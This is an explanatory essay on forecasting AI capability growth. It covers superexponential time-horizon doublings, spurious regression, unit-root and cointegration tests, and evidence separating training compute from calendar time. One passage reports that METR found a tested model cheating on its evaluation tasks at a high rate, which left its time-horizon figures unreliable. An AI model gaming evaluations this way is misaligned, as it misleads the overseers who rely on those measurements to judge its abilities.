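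METR accepts that AGI would probably have an infinite time horizon, and therefore that growth will eventually become superexponential. But it left such a forecast out of its original paper because it would have had to guess whether each doubling would take 10% or 20% less time than the last.

### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last. If the first takes four months, the next takes 3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92. In general, if the first doubling takes T months and each one is shorter by a fraction q, the time for n doublings is

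t = T × (1 − (1 − q)^n) / q

If the first doubling takes T months and each later doubling takes a fraction q less time than the one before, the total time approaches T / q but never exceeds it. With T = 4 and q = 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Counting from March 2025, the 40 months end in July 2028, which fits the 2028 date for AGI that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland calculated at the time.

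The same pattern can be written as a horizon that depends on time:

h(t) = h₀ × (1 − t / t*)^(−c), where t* = T / q and c = log 2 / −log(1 − q)

For q = 0.1, c is about 6.6. After 20 of the 40 months, the horizon has grown about 96-fold, compared with 32-fold if every doubling took four months. After 36 months, it has grown almost 4 million-fold, compared with 512-fold. Most of the difference comes near the end, so a forecaster learns little from the early part of the curve about when it will end.

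| Reduction per doubling | From 16 hours to a working month | From 16 hours to eight working years | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 months | 40 months | Never |
| 2% | 13 months | 37 months | 200 months |
| 5% | 13 months | 32 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 12 months | 26 months | 40 months |
| 20% | 11 months | 18 months | 20 months |

The percentage, q, has little effect on when AI reaches a one-month horizon, but it determines whether the horizon becomes unlimited in under two years or in nearly 17. The total time is sensitive to q because q is a small number in the denominator. Raising q from 10% to 11% shortens the total by less than four months, but lowering it from 3% to 2% adds five and a half years. As q approaches zero, the total goes to infinity.

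Past data give only a rough value for q. The horizon doubled about every 7.3 months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and every 4.4 months between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. The midpoints of those two periods are about seven doublings apart, so each doubling took about 7% less time than the one before. That figure uses a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, and using the ends of METR's interval instead gives 5% or 8%. If the pattern continued from March 2026, the horizon would become infinite in late 2032 at 5% and in late 2028 at 8%. If growth sped up only once, when companies began training models to reason, the right value of q for the future could be zero.

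Newer measurements don't narrow the range, because METR can no longer measure the best models precisely. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard setup (METR, 2026). R&D World reports that the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

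### What AI-assisted research would have to do

Doublings could keep getting shorter if better AI sped up the research behind the next doubling. Suppose that every doubling takes the same amount of research work, and that AI does its share instantly, so only the human share takes time. For each doubling to be 10% shorter than the last, the human share must also shrink by 10% each time, to 90%, then 81%, then 73%. If the first doubling takes four months, the whole series takes 40, and the human share falls in a straight line over that period, by 2.5 percentage points a month. It reaches half after 20 months, a tenth after 36 and zero after 40.

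AI would therefore have to take over the last and hardest parts of research as steadily as the easy ones. The evidence so far is uneven. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. METR warns in a note that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes a person longer.

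The amount of work per doubling would also have to stay constant. If each doubling needed 11% more work than the last, the extra work would cancel a 10% reduction in the human share, and the doubling time would stay at four months. Improvements usually get harder to find. The recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that AI has more than offset this. However, Infobae reports that METR's staff heard that research there still advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work.

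Computation sets another limit. After 30 doublings in the 10% pattern, each one would take about five days, less time than companies need to train a large model, so the pattern could not continue to infinity. The forecast does not need it to, because thirteen doublings from 16 hours would give a horizon of about 65 working years, longer than a human career. Those doublings would take 30 months, and the last would take about five weeks, so AI companies would have to sustain that pace only briefly.

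Task lengths inside AI companies don't yet show the pattern. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a superexponential path for coding ability. Naam writes that on this path AI would already complete tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. By Naam's estimates, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, so the scenario overstated real-world task lengths more than 100-fold. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, and an expert in the field might finish a task up to ten times faster. The AI Futures Project expected this difference.

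A 100-fold gap is less than seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each, so even a large error in the level might not change the shape of the forecast. The growth rate is a bigger problem for the forecast, because at the pace implied by OpenAI's success rates between March and October 2026, the company's 80% horizon would take nearly two years to double.

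## Spurious regression, detrending and unit roots in AI data

Any forecast of capability from compute requires an estimate of the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to compute. The easiest way to estimate it is to plot past models' horizons against their training compute on log scales and measure the slope. The points fall near a line, but that proves little, because any two quantities that rise steadily for years will do the same. Statisticians have known about this problem for a century and have tests and corrections for it, but most of these require much more data than AI has produced.

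### Correlations between unrelated series

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, found a correlation of 0.95 between the share of marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate, both of which fell between 1866 and 1911. By the usual formula, the odds against getting that from 46 unrelated pairs of numbers were many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was "simply sheer nonsense", though he imagined an enthusiast crediting both declines to the progress of science.

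The formula fails because it treats each year as an independent observation. A slowly changing death rate is about the same this year as last year, so 46 consecutive years hold far less information than 46 random draws. To measure the effect, Yule took samples of ten observations from unrelated artificial series and calculated 600 correlations for each type of series.

| Type of series | Correlations beyond ±0.8 |
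|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | Under 1% |
| Running totals of random numbers (random walks) | 12% |
| Running totals of random walks | 58% |

The running total of a random walk keeps rising or falling for long stretches because both its level and its changes persist. Compute and AI spending have grown for years without a break, so they resemble the bottom row more than the top row.

Longer series don't solve the problem of spurious correlation. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner calculated in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* that the correlation between two long, unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. In a simulation with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83.

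Regressions go wrong in the same way. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. A standard test at the 5% level should have found a relation in about five pairs, but it found one in about three-quarters. The t-ratio, which is the slope divided by its standard error, averaged 4.5 in absolute value instead of the expected 0.8. Keeping false alarms at 5% would have required a t-ratio cutoff of about 11 instead of 2. When they regressed one walk on five unrelated walks, the false alarm rate rose to 96% and R² averaged 0.59.

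False alarms fell to between 2% and 10% when they compared changes from one step to the next instead of levels. They also cite a regression of British consumption on other spending and the money stock from 1947 to 1962. Its adjusted R² was 0.99 in levels but −0.03 in changes, so the variables explained none of the changes in consumption.

One warning sign is the Durbin-Watson statistic, which a researcher calculates from the regression's errors:

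d = Σ(e_t − e_(t−1))² / Σe_t²

Here e_t is the error in period t. The statistic is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated and near 0 when each error is close to the one before. It averaged 0.32 for Granger and Newbold's pairs of random walks and 2.00 for the changes in those walks. They conclude that a regression with strongly related errors is misspecified, whatever its R².

*Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (Phillips, 1986) showed that when one random walk is regressed on another, unrelated one, more data makes the t-ratio more misleading. A bigger sample pins down the slope between two related quantities, but between unrelated random walks the slope and R² never settle at zero. *Illustrating Spurious Regressions* (Giles, 2015) describes them as approaching random values. The usual standard error still shrinks as the sample grows, so the t-ratio rises without limit,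 roughly doubling each time the data quadruple. The Durbin-Watson statistic also falls toward zero, which makes it a clearer warning of a spurious regression.

### Two kinds of trend

The right correction depends on how a series behaves after a shock. Let y be the logarithm of the time horizon, or of compute, and let g be its average growth per period. A trend-stationary series varies around a fixed line:

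y_t = a + g × t + u_t, where u_t = ρ × u_(t−1) + ε_t and ρ is between −1 and 1

The new shock in each period is ε_t, and u_t is the distance from the line. Because ρ is smaller than 1 in size, that distance fades. A series with a unit root has no line to return to:

y_t = g + y_(t−1) + ε_t

Each shock moves the starting point for all later growth. The name comes from ρ, which in this case equals exactly 1.

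Trend-stationary series and unit-root series with drift both rise by g per period on average and can look the same on a chart over a few years, but they lead to different forecasts. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about three doublings above where the old seven-month trend would have put it. If the series is trend-stationary and distances from the line shrink by 20% a quarter, that lead would fall to 1.2 doublings after a year and 0.5 after two, as growth slowed. With a unit root, the expected lead stays at three doublings indefinitely. A forecaster who continues from the latest model is assuming something close to a unit root, and one who expects a return to the line is assuming trend-stationarity. Under a unit root, forecast errors also keep growing the further ahead the forecast, while under trend-stationarity they level off.

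The remedy for trend-stationary series is to detrend them by fitting a line to each series, subtracting it, and comparing the residuals. For AI data, this tests whether models with more compute than was usual for their date also had longer horizons than was usual. The remedy for series with a unit root is differencing, which compares changes between periods. This tests whether horizons grew faster when compute grew faster.

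### False patterns from the wrong correction

Detrending a random walk creates false cycles. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) showed that the residuals swing in a wave whose typical length is 0.83 times the length of the sample. The data on AI time horizons cover a little over seven years, so the wave would last about six. A random walk would therefore often produce a chart with models above the fitted line in 2019, below it in 2023 and above it again in 2026, which most people would interpret as accelerating progress.

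A later paper by the same economists, *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, reports that regressing a trendless random walk on the date gives an R² of about 0.44, regardless of sample length. Standard tests are strongly biased toward finding a trend in such a series. Two unrelated random walks also remain spuriously correlated after detrending, so compute and capability can appear related when they are not, even after a trend is subtracted from both.

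Differencing a trend-stationary series can make successive changes negatively correlated even if progress is perfectly smooth. If each measurement has an independent error, each change includes the errors at both ends, so one error affects two successive changes in opposite directions. For example, if METR overestimates a model's time horizon by a factor of two, the gain from the previous model looks too large and the gain to the next model looks too small.

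Errors in the explanatory variable do more damage, because they shrink the estimated slope. Stock and Watson (1988) demonstrate this in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series* with an artificial economy in which people consume exactly their permanent income, so the true slope is 1. Measured income also includes random temporary income. Regressing consumption on measured income gave a slope of 0.94 in levels. In changes, the slope was 0.28 in a typical run, with a median of 0.33 over 1,000 runs.

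The figure of one-third follows from the variances. The change in permanent income each period has variance 1. Temporary income also has variance 1, and since each change in income includes two draws of it, it adds 2. Only one-third of the variance in income changes therefore comes from the part that affects consumption. By the same arithmetic, if compute growth between successive AI models typically varies by a factor of two around its average, and each compute estimate is off by a similar factor, differencing cuts the estimated elasticity to a third of its true value.

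### Testing which kind of trend a series has

The most common test for a unit root is the Dickey-Fuller test. It regresses the change in a series on its previous level:

Δy_t = a + g × t + φ × y_(t−1) + ε_t

In this equation φ equals ρ − 1. If the series tends to return to its line, high values come before slow growth and φ is negative. If it has a unit root, φ is zero. The test's null hypothesis, or starting assumption, is that φ is zero. A researcher rejects it only if the t-ratio on φ is negative enough. The augmented version adds past changes in the series to the equation to absorb short-run patterns.

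The usual cutoffs for t-ratios do not apply when testing for a unit root, so Dickey and Fuller worked out stricter ones. *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026) tests 1,992 observations of a bond index and reports a t-ratio of −1.37, well short of the −2.86 needed to reject a unit root at the 5% level. Adding a time trend barely changed it. The paper therefore analyses changes in the index instead of its level.

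Failing to reject a unit root is weak evidence that there is one, because a short or noisy series rarely gives a clear result either way. The KPSS test (Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin) instead takes stationarity around a trend as its null hypothesis. It splits a series into a trend line, a stationary error and a random walk, and tests whether the random walk's steps have zero variance. Researchers often run it alongside a unit-root test.

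| Dickey-Fuller | KPSS | Usual conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unit root rejected | Stationarity not rejected | Trend-stationary, so detrend |
| Unit root not rejected | Stationarity rejected | Unit root, so difference |
| Unit root not rejected | Stationarity not rejected | Too little data to tell |
| Unit root rejected | Stationarity rejected | Neither description fits, perhaps because the trend changed |

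An ordinary regression can mislead even when a unit root has been ruled out. In *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, Granger, Hyung and Jeon found false relations between independent stationary series whose successive values were strongly correlated, and the problem persisted at every sample size.

### Cointegration

Differencing discards information about levels, which is a loss if two series move together in the long run. Engle and Granger developed a method for testing whether they do. Two series with unit roots are cointegrated if some linear combination of them, such as log h − β × log C, is stationary. Each series may drift without limit, but the combination keeps returning to a fixed average.

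In Engle and Granger's method, the researcher checks that each series has a unit root, regresses one on the other, and tests whether the regression errors also have a unit root. If they don't, the series are cointegrated. The last step needs stricter cutoffs than an ordinary Dickey-Fuller test because least squares produces errors that may look stationary even when the series are unrelated (Whelan, 2011, *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*). When two series are cointegrated, the slope from a levels regression is not spurious, and it approaches its true value unusually fast as data accumulate.

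Cointegration also implies that at least one of the series corrects itself:

Δlog h_t = α + θ × (log h_(t−1) − β × log C_(t−1)) + ε_t

Whelan's version also includes past changes in both series. If θ is negative, a horizon that has run ahead of compute grows more slowly until compute catches up. Faster compute growth can also close the gap, if laboratories respond to a strong model by buying more chips. A forecaster who believes compute determines capability should therefore expect either slower horizon growth or a burst of compute spending after a model like Mythos Preview.

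Passing the test would not show which series causes the other, because the two would also stay together if investors paid for more compute when models improved.

The first step of the procedure is easy to skip, but skipping it can give misleading results with AI data. Suppose compute and horizons are unrelated but both trend-stationary. Multiplying log compute by the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth and subtracting the result from log horizon cancels the trends, leaving only stationary noise. The errors then pass the test for cointegration, even though the two quantities share only steady growth.

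### Trend breaks that look like unit roots

The Dickey-Fuller test assumes that a trend-stationary series follows a single straight line. In 1989 the economist Pierre Perron showed that a series that is stationary around a line with one break can be mistaken for a series with a unit root. Suppose horizons double every seven months until early 2024 and every four months afterward, with small random errors. A single line fitted to the logarithms of all the data will be too high or too low for years at a time. The test does not distinguish these long runs of errors from shocks that never fade, so it will usually fail to reject a unit root.

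Stock and Watson describe a 1982 study in which Nelson and Plosser tested 14 annual US series, each 60 to 100 years long, and could not reject a unit root in any except unemployment. Perron allowed for a fall in level at the crash of 1929 and then rejected a unit root in most of the same series. Perron also rejected one in quarterly US output since the Second World War, after allowing for slower growth following the 1973 oil shock. Critics replied that Perron had picked the dates after seeing what happened. Zivot and Andrews later searched the data for the date of each break, adjusted the cutoffs for that search, and found weaker evidence against unit roots.

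AI forecasters face the same problem with the apparent acceleration of 2024. A piecewise fit in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* starts the faster trend around February or March of that year, but OpenAI did not release o1-preview until September, and several models without reasoning are already on the faster trend. Epoch AI dates its break to the release of the first reasoning models, and finds that the best ECI score has since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

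Part of the break could come from measuring horizons in human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that a jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models covered most of that easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, which would make growth look faster in those years. This effect cannot explain the fast growth after 2024, when horizons were already past the easier range. It also cannot explain why the ECI sped up, since that index does not use human times, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that both measures may share an artefact, because benchmarks partly reflect the models that were available when people designed them.

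Searching for a break date adds uncertainty that forecasters often leave out. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how efficiently AI systems choose experiments, finds that its score doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every 3 months after. The 95% interval for the later doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months if the break date is fixed, and 1.7 to 5.0 months if the analysis re-estimates the date in each random resample. Even the wider interval excludes the earlier 14-month doubling time, so the evidence for a break holds in this case.

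### The regression of task length on compute

In 2025 a LessWrong user combined METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* reports a slope of 0.694 on log scales, with an R² of 0.73, so ten times the compute went with a horizon about five times (10^0.694) longer. With only four GPT models the fit was tighter, but the slope fell to 0.509, so ten times the compute went with a horizon 3.2 times longer. A line can fit any two points exactly, so a good fit to four means little.

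The "kind of" in the title refers to algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon, and the author writes that the data cannot separate more compute from better methods. The problem goes further than that, because the slope would appear even if compute had no effect at all. Suppose that horizon and compute each follow the calendar:

log h = a + g_h × t

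log C = c + g_C × t

Neither equation contains the other quantity. Solving the second for t and substituting it into the first gives

log h = (a − c × g_h / g_C) + (g_h / g_C) × log C

A log-log plot of horizon against compute is therefore a perfect line, with a slope equal to the ratio of the growth rates. A horizon that doubles every seven months doubles 1.71 times a year, and compute that quadruples each year doubles twice a year. The fitted elasticity is 1.71 / 2 = 0.86, although neither quantity affects the other.

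Random shocks don't change this result. Whelan proves that when two unrelated series drift upward, the slope from regressing one on the other tends toward the ratio of their drifts. In a simulation with drifts of 0.2 and 0.1 and 500 periods, the slope averaged 2.0 and the t-ratio averaged 233. The same result holds for trend-stationary series.

The LessWrong slopes are close to what would result if both variables simply grew over time. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows 5× a year, or 2.32 doublings, which gives a slope of 1.71 / 2.32 = 0.74. The GPT models' slope of 0.509 would follow if their compute grew about tenfold a year, which is roughly what most estimates show between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

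The R² of 0.73 doesn't help either. Suppose models are spread evenly over six years, compute quadruples each year, and the horizon doubles 1.71 times a year. Each model's compute and horizon vary around their trends by a typical factor of two, independently of each other. The expected R² is then about 0.83 between horizon and compute, and about 0.90 between horizon and date. The post's author was surprised that task length correlated better with release date than with compute. In this example that happens because compute has no effect, but it would also happen if compute mattered and Epoch AI's estimates of it were noisy.

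A ratio of growth rates changes when those rates change, which a true elasticity should not do. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that the horizon doubles about every four months in METR's newer data, or three times a year. With compute still quadrupling every year, the same regression on recent models would give 1.5 instead of 0.86. Taken literally, the higher number would mean that each doubling of compute had nearly twice the effect it used to have, but a simpler explanation is that something besides training compute sped up.

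Long extrapolations magnify these differences. The post's author estimates that 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips running for a year could supply about 10^31 operations, enough for a horizon of about two and a half months, and that a 100-year horizon, 480 times as long, would need 10^35. With a slope of 0.694, that increase in horizon takes about 7,000 times as much compute. With a slope of 0.509 and the same starting point, it takes nearly 200,000 times as much.

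### Adding the date as a second variable

A natural repair is to include the release date in the regression, so that compute gets credit only for what the calendar can't explain:

log h = a + b × log C + c × t + e

The coefficient b is the elasticity that forecasters want. Including the date in a least squares regression gives the same estimate of b as subtracting a linear trend from each series and regressing one set of residuals on the other. All the information about b therefore comes from models whose compute was unusually high or low for their date. If compute had followed its trend exactly, log C would be linear in t, and any combination of b and c that gave the right total growth would fit equally well.

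In practice compute deviates a little from its trend, and the standard error of b depends on how much. It is roughly σ / (s × √n), where σ is the horizon's typical scatter, s is compute's typical distance from its own trend, and n is the number of models. The table assumes 20 models released over six years, compute that quadruples every year, and a horizon that scatters by a factor of two.

| Typical distance of compute from its trend | Share of compute's variation explained by the date | 95% margin of error on b |
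|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 92% | ±0.47 |
| Factor of 1.4 | 98% | ±0.94 |
| Factor of 1.2 | 99.5% | ±1.9 |

Plausible values of b range from zero, if capability only tracks the calendar date, to about 0.9. Even the margin in the top row is barely narrow enough to distinguish those two values. Narrowing it to ±0.1 would take nearly 400 models.

If estimation errors account for half the variance in compute's measured deviations from trend, the fitted b will be about half its true value. If the series have unit roots, their deviations from trend can also correlate by chance, as Nelson and Kang found.

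The meaning of b changes too. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute raises the horizon directly and also by enabling experiments that improve methods. The experiments' contribution grows steadily, so it ends up in the coefficient on the date. A perfect estimate of b would equal their direct elasticity of about 0.45, while the full effect of compute growth would be nearly twice as large. A forecaster who used b alone to predict the effect of a compute slowdown would expect too small a delay.

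### Why the tests can't settle the question

No published study appears to have run Dickey-Fuller, KPSS or cointegration tests on AI capability data. The closest work uses other data. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) tests for cointegration between patent counts for AI, AI-enhanced robots and traditional robots, country by country. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) relates share prices to technology proxies and finds that the relation was unstable in both the dot-com and AI periods.

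Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closest for capability itself. It fits eight curves to the early data for each of four capability measures and scores each curve on how well it predicts the later data. It then drops observations to see whether the ranking changes, and describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

A researcher who ran the formal tests would probably learn little, because there are so few models. Ge and colleagues had 15 time horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian had 26. For comparison, *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026) tested whether the correlation between Irish data-center electricity use and economic output had changed, and with 39 observations it could not reject a constant correlation. Epoch AI found no acceleration in one of its four measures, an index based on the WeirdML benchmark, but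 notes that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and so little power to detect a break.

More frequent releases would help less than they seem to, because testing whether a lead over the trend fades requires waiting long enough for it to fade. Seven years of horizon data contain only a few such episodes, whether laboratories release three notable models a year or thirty. Nelson and Plosser had at least 60 years of data and still could not reject unit roots.

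Release dates are also irregular, while the standard equations assume equal time steps. Four models that set ECI records, o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, came out at intervals of 96, 104 and 16 days. In a random walk the variance of a change is proportional to the time it covers, so the 104-day change should have 6.5 times the variance of the 16-day one. A test that counts each release as one period assumes the two variances are equal.

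Epoch AI also analysed daily versions of its data, filling the gaps between records by either carrying the best score forward or drawing straight lines. This suited Epoch's purpose of stopping a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. But it would turn those four records into 217 daily values without adding information, and a unit-root test would treat each value as new evidence. Drawing straight lines also makes the changes persist for months, and Yule found the most nonsense-correlations in series with this property.

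Forecasters usually keep only the models that set a record, which distorts the series further. Suppose models scatter around a line on which the horizon doubles every four months, and one lands at four times its expected value. A typical model won't beat it for eight months. The chart shows a jump and then a gap, and it omits the ordinary models that would show the line had not moved. Keeping only the records therefore makes a trend-stationary series look more like one with a unit root. It also removes differences in compute between models. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that the correlation would plausibly be much better if people trained efficient models of many sizes, since the chart includes only the frontier.

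Compute is the least reliable series. Epoch AI's database had no compute figures for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 when the LessWrong author used it. Another commenter filled the gap by having o3 estimate each OpenAI model's "effective training compute", but warned that this didn't really make sense. If someone estimates missing values from a model's date or performance, the estimates themselves will create a relation in the regression.

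The makeup of training compute has also changed. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use compute for synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning. Total training compute therefore covers different activities for GPT-3 than for a 2026 model, and a statistical test may pick up that change as a break in the relation between compute and capability.

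### What a forecaster can do instead

A spurious slope can still predict well while both trends last. If compute keeps quadrupling every year and the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, an elasticity of 0.86 predicts the horizon correctly, and so does the date alone. The three assumptions below fit the past equally well but give different forecasts if compute growth falls from 4× to 2× a year.

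| Assumed elasticity of horizon to compute | Growth from other causes | New doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 doublings a year | 7 months | 24 months |
| 0.45 | 0.81 doublings a year | 9.5 months | 32 months |
| 0.86 | None | 14 months | 47 months |

A forecast that assumes a compute slowdown should show all three rows, or give evidence from outside the trend for choosing one. Comparing models of different sizes within the same family can provide such evidence, because they share the same methods. Granger and Newbold accept that a strong theory makes a levels regression less vulnerable, but think most theories are too vague about timing and errors to give much protection. The case for compute rests on more than the correlation, because training requires compute and larger models usually do better than smaller ones built the same way. That supports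 an elasticity above zero but does not determine its size.

They also advise fitting the relation in both levels and changes and checking whether the results agree. With so few models, changes over long periods are more reliable than changes from one release to the next. Since 2023, horizon growth has sped up from about 3× a year to as much as 10×, while growth in sales of AI computing power has slowed from about 6× a year to 2.5×. Both rose throughout, so their levels correlate strongly even though their growth rates moved in opposite directions. This is a single comparison, and world chip sales are a poor measure of any one laboratory's compute, but it suggests that the correlation in levels comes mostly from the shared upward trend. In contrast, Imas and Garicano find that faster growth in inputs explains much of the acceleration, so the choice of input series matters a great deal.

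Forecasters could also get more useful variation in their data by including models that did not set records, especially those trained with much more or less compute than was usual at the time. When researchers have to estimate compute, publishing a range for each model would let others test how much the slope depends on the estimates.

The most informative data will come if compute growth slows, as OpenAI's spending projections imply it will after about 2028. After two years of halved compute growth, the time horizon would have grown 10.8-fold if its elasticity with respect to compute is zero, 5.8-fold if it is 0.45 and 3.3-fold if it is 0.86. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 3.3, somewhat more than METR's typical error for a single model. Distinguishing the middle case from the other two would take several more years. Forecasters who record their elasticity estimates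 before the slowdown will have a fair test, because they can't later adjust the slope or the break date to fit the results.

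## Evidence that separates compute from the passage of time

Training compute has risen over time for so long that a regression on past frontier models can't show whether capability tracks compute or the date. Forecasters can learn more from cases where the two didn't move together. Companies sometimes release several models on the same day with vastly different amounts of training compute. Capability has also improved faster at times when training compute kept growing at its usual pace. In older industries, a war could change how much factories produced for reasons unrelated to the technology.

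### Models of different sizes, built the same way

Meta released three Llama 3.1 models on the same day in July 2024, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Meta trained all three on the same text, so the largest took roughly 50 times as much compute to train as the smallest. The larger models are generally more capable, and their release date can't explain the difference.

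Whitfill and colleagues used families like this to test their model, in which horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. The model implies that

log h = a + γ × log A + γ × log C

where h is the time horizon, A stands for algorithms, C for training compute and γ for the elasticity. Models in one family share the same methods, so A is a constant. Plotting log h against log C should therefore give a straight line with slope γ, and every family should have the same slope, even if one family has better methods than another.

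They chose Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 because both companies varied the compute while keeping the algorithms almost unchanged. They believed there was little distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Distillation would make the small models perform better than their own compute could explain. For Llama, they measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. For Qwen, they inferred horizons from benchmark scores. They left the smallest Qwen model out of one benchmark, a set of difficult science questions, because the next size up already scored close to random guessing.

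This gave 30 data points, but they are not all independent, because the two families contain only about ten models in total and several points describe the same model on different benchmarks.

The researchers fitted one slope to all the data, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained a proportion of 0.906 of the variation left after the constants, which they call the shared-slope R². This would be 1 only if every group had the same slope and every point lay exactly on its line.

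The points level off at the top, where extra compute helped less than the line predicts. One explanation is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The 8-billion-parameter model was too small to make full use of that text, so making it larger helped a great deal. At 405 billion parameters, the model was nearly large enough for the text, so increasing its size alone helped less. Developers of frontier models have probably kept the ratio of text to model size closer to constant.

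To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the "Chinchilla" formula, which predicts a model's training error from its size and the amount of training text. They calculated each model's error and then the least compute that could have reached it with an ideal balance of size and text. Using this adjusted compute raised the shared-slope R² to 0.949, and their elasticity of about 0.45 comes from this fit. Letting the slope fall as compute rises raised R² again, to 0.972, so part of the levelling may be real.

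The result is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, but much weaker evidence for the exact value. Across the roughly 10,000-fold range of compute in the data, an elasticity of 0.45 makes the horizon about 65 times longer, and the passage of time can't explain the difference. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and shows some flattening. They add that it can't distinguish their theory from any other with a constant elasticity. The test holds methods fixed, so it can't show whether better methods depend on compute.

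Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

C_m = k × log F + b

where C_m is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of its methods. They estimated k separately from three generations of Llama, each with four models, and averaged the results to get 0.168. They then calculated b for every model and found that among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year. A gain of that size is worth exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 times as much compute. Better methods therefore cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year.

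Frontier capability rose about 0.55 units a year in total, so methods accounted for a little over half of the rise. This estimate is very uncertain because each generation of Llama gives a different k.

| Family | k | Annual cut in compute needed (95% interval) | Implied elasticity of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10×) | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10×) | 0.74 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50×) | 0.44 |

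The last column multiplies k by 3.69, the factor that links the index to the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Llama 3.1 gives 0.44, almost exactly the figure Whitfill and colleagues estimated, partly from the same models. The two older generations give much higher values. If compute quadruples every year and the horizon doubles every seven months, compute directly accounts for about half of the growth at an elasticity of 0.44 and about four-fifths at 0.7.

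Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs. They are more suspicious of its estimate than of the others, but saw no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which they didn't have enough data to test. If new methods help large models more than small ones, a single yearly figure for algorithmic progress is wrong for at least some models.

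### Faster progress in 2024 and 2025 without faster compute growth

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that in 2024 and 2025 AI companies made about two years' worth of ordinary progress ahead of schedule, while their compute costs rose no faster than before. If horizon growth followed compute growth, the two should have sped up together. The paper concludes that capability depends less on compute than people had believed, because companies can discover new ways of training that use only a fraction of their compute.

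With the parameter values that Whitfill and colleagues cite, the horizon's exponential growth rate is 0.89 times that of research and development (R&D) compute. A horizon that grows 10× a year would then need R&D compute to grow about 13× a year (10^(1/0.89)), but OpenAI's total computing power grew only about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025.

Other measures also show a speed-up, but its size varies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Ho and colleagues, using an earlier version of the index, also found that capability began to grow 95% faster in April 2024.

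Their method for finding such breaks often raises false alarms. When they ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, not to confirm them. The 2024 break is more credible than a single alarm because METR's horizons, which come from different tests, also began growing faster that year.

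Compute may still have contributed more than its steady growth suggests, because companies changed how they used it. Epoch AI notes that over the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and increased inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model after training. A reasoning model can use many times more inference compute on a question than its predecessor did, and training compute figures don't include it.

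Total training compute can also hide rapid growth in one part of it. Suppose a company's total quadruples every year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 20% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 320-fold, or about 18× a year. After that, its share can grow at most fivefold. This limit is why *METR Time Horizons* expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Commenters on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggest other causes of faster progress that would need little extra compute, such as cleaner training data and the publication of a better reinforcement learning method.

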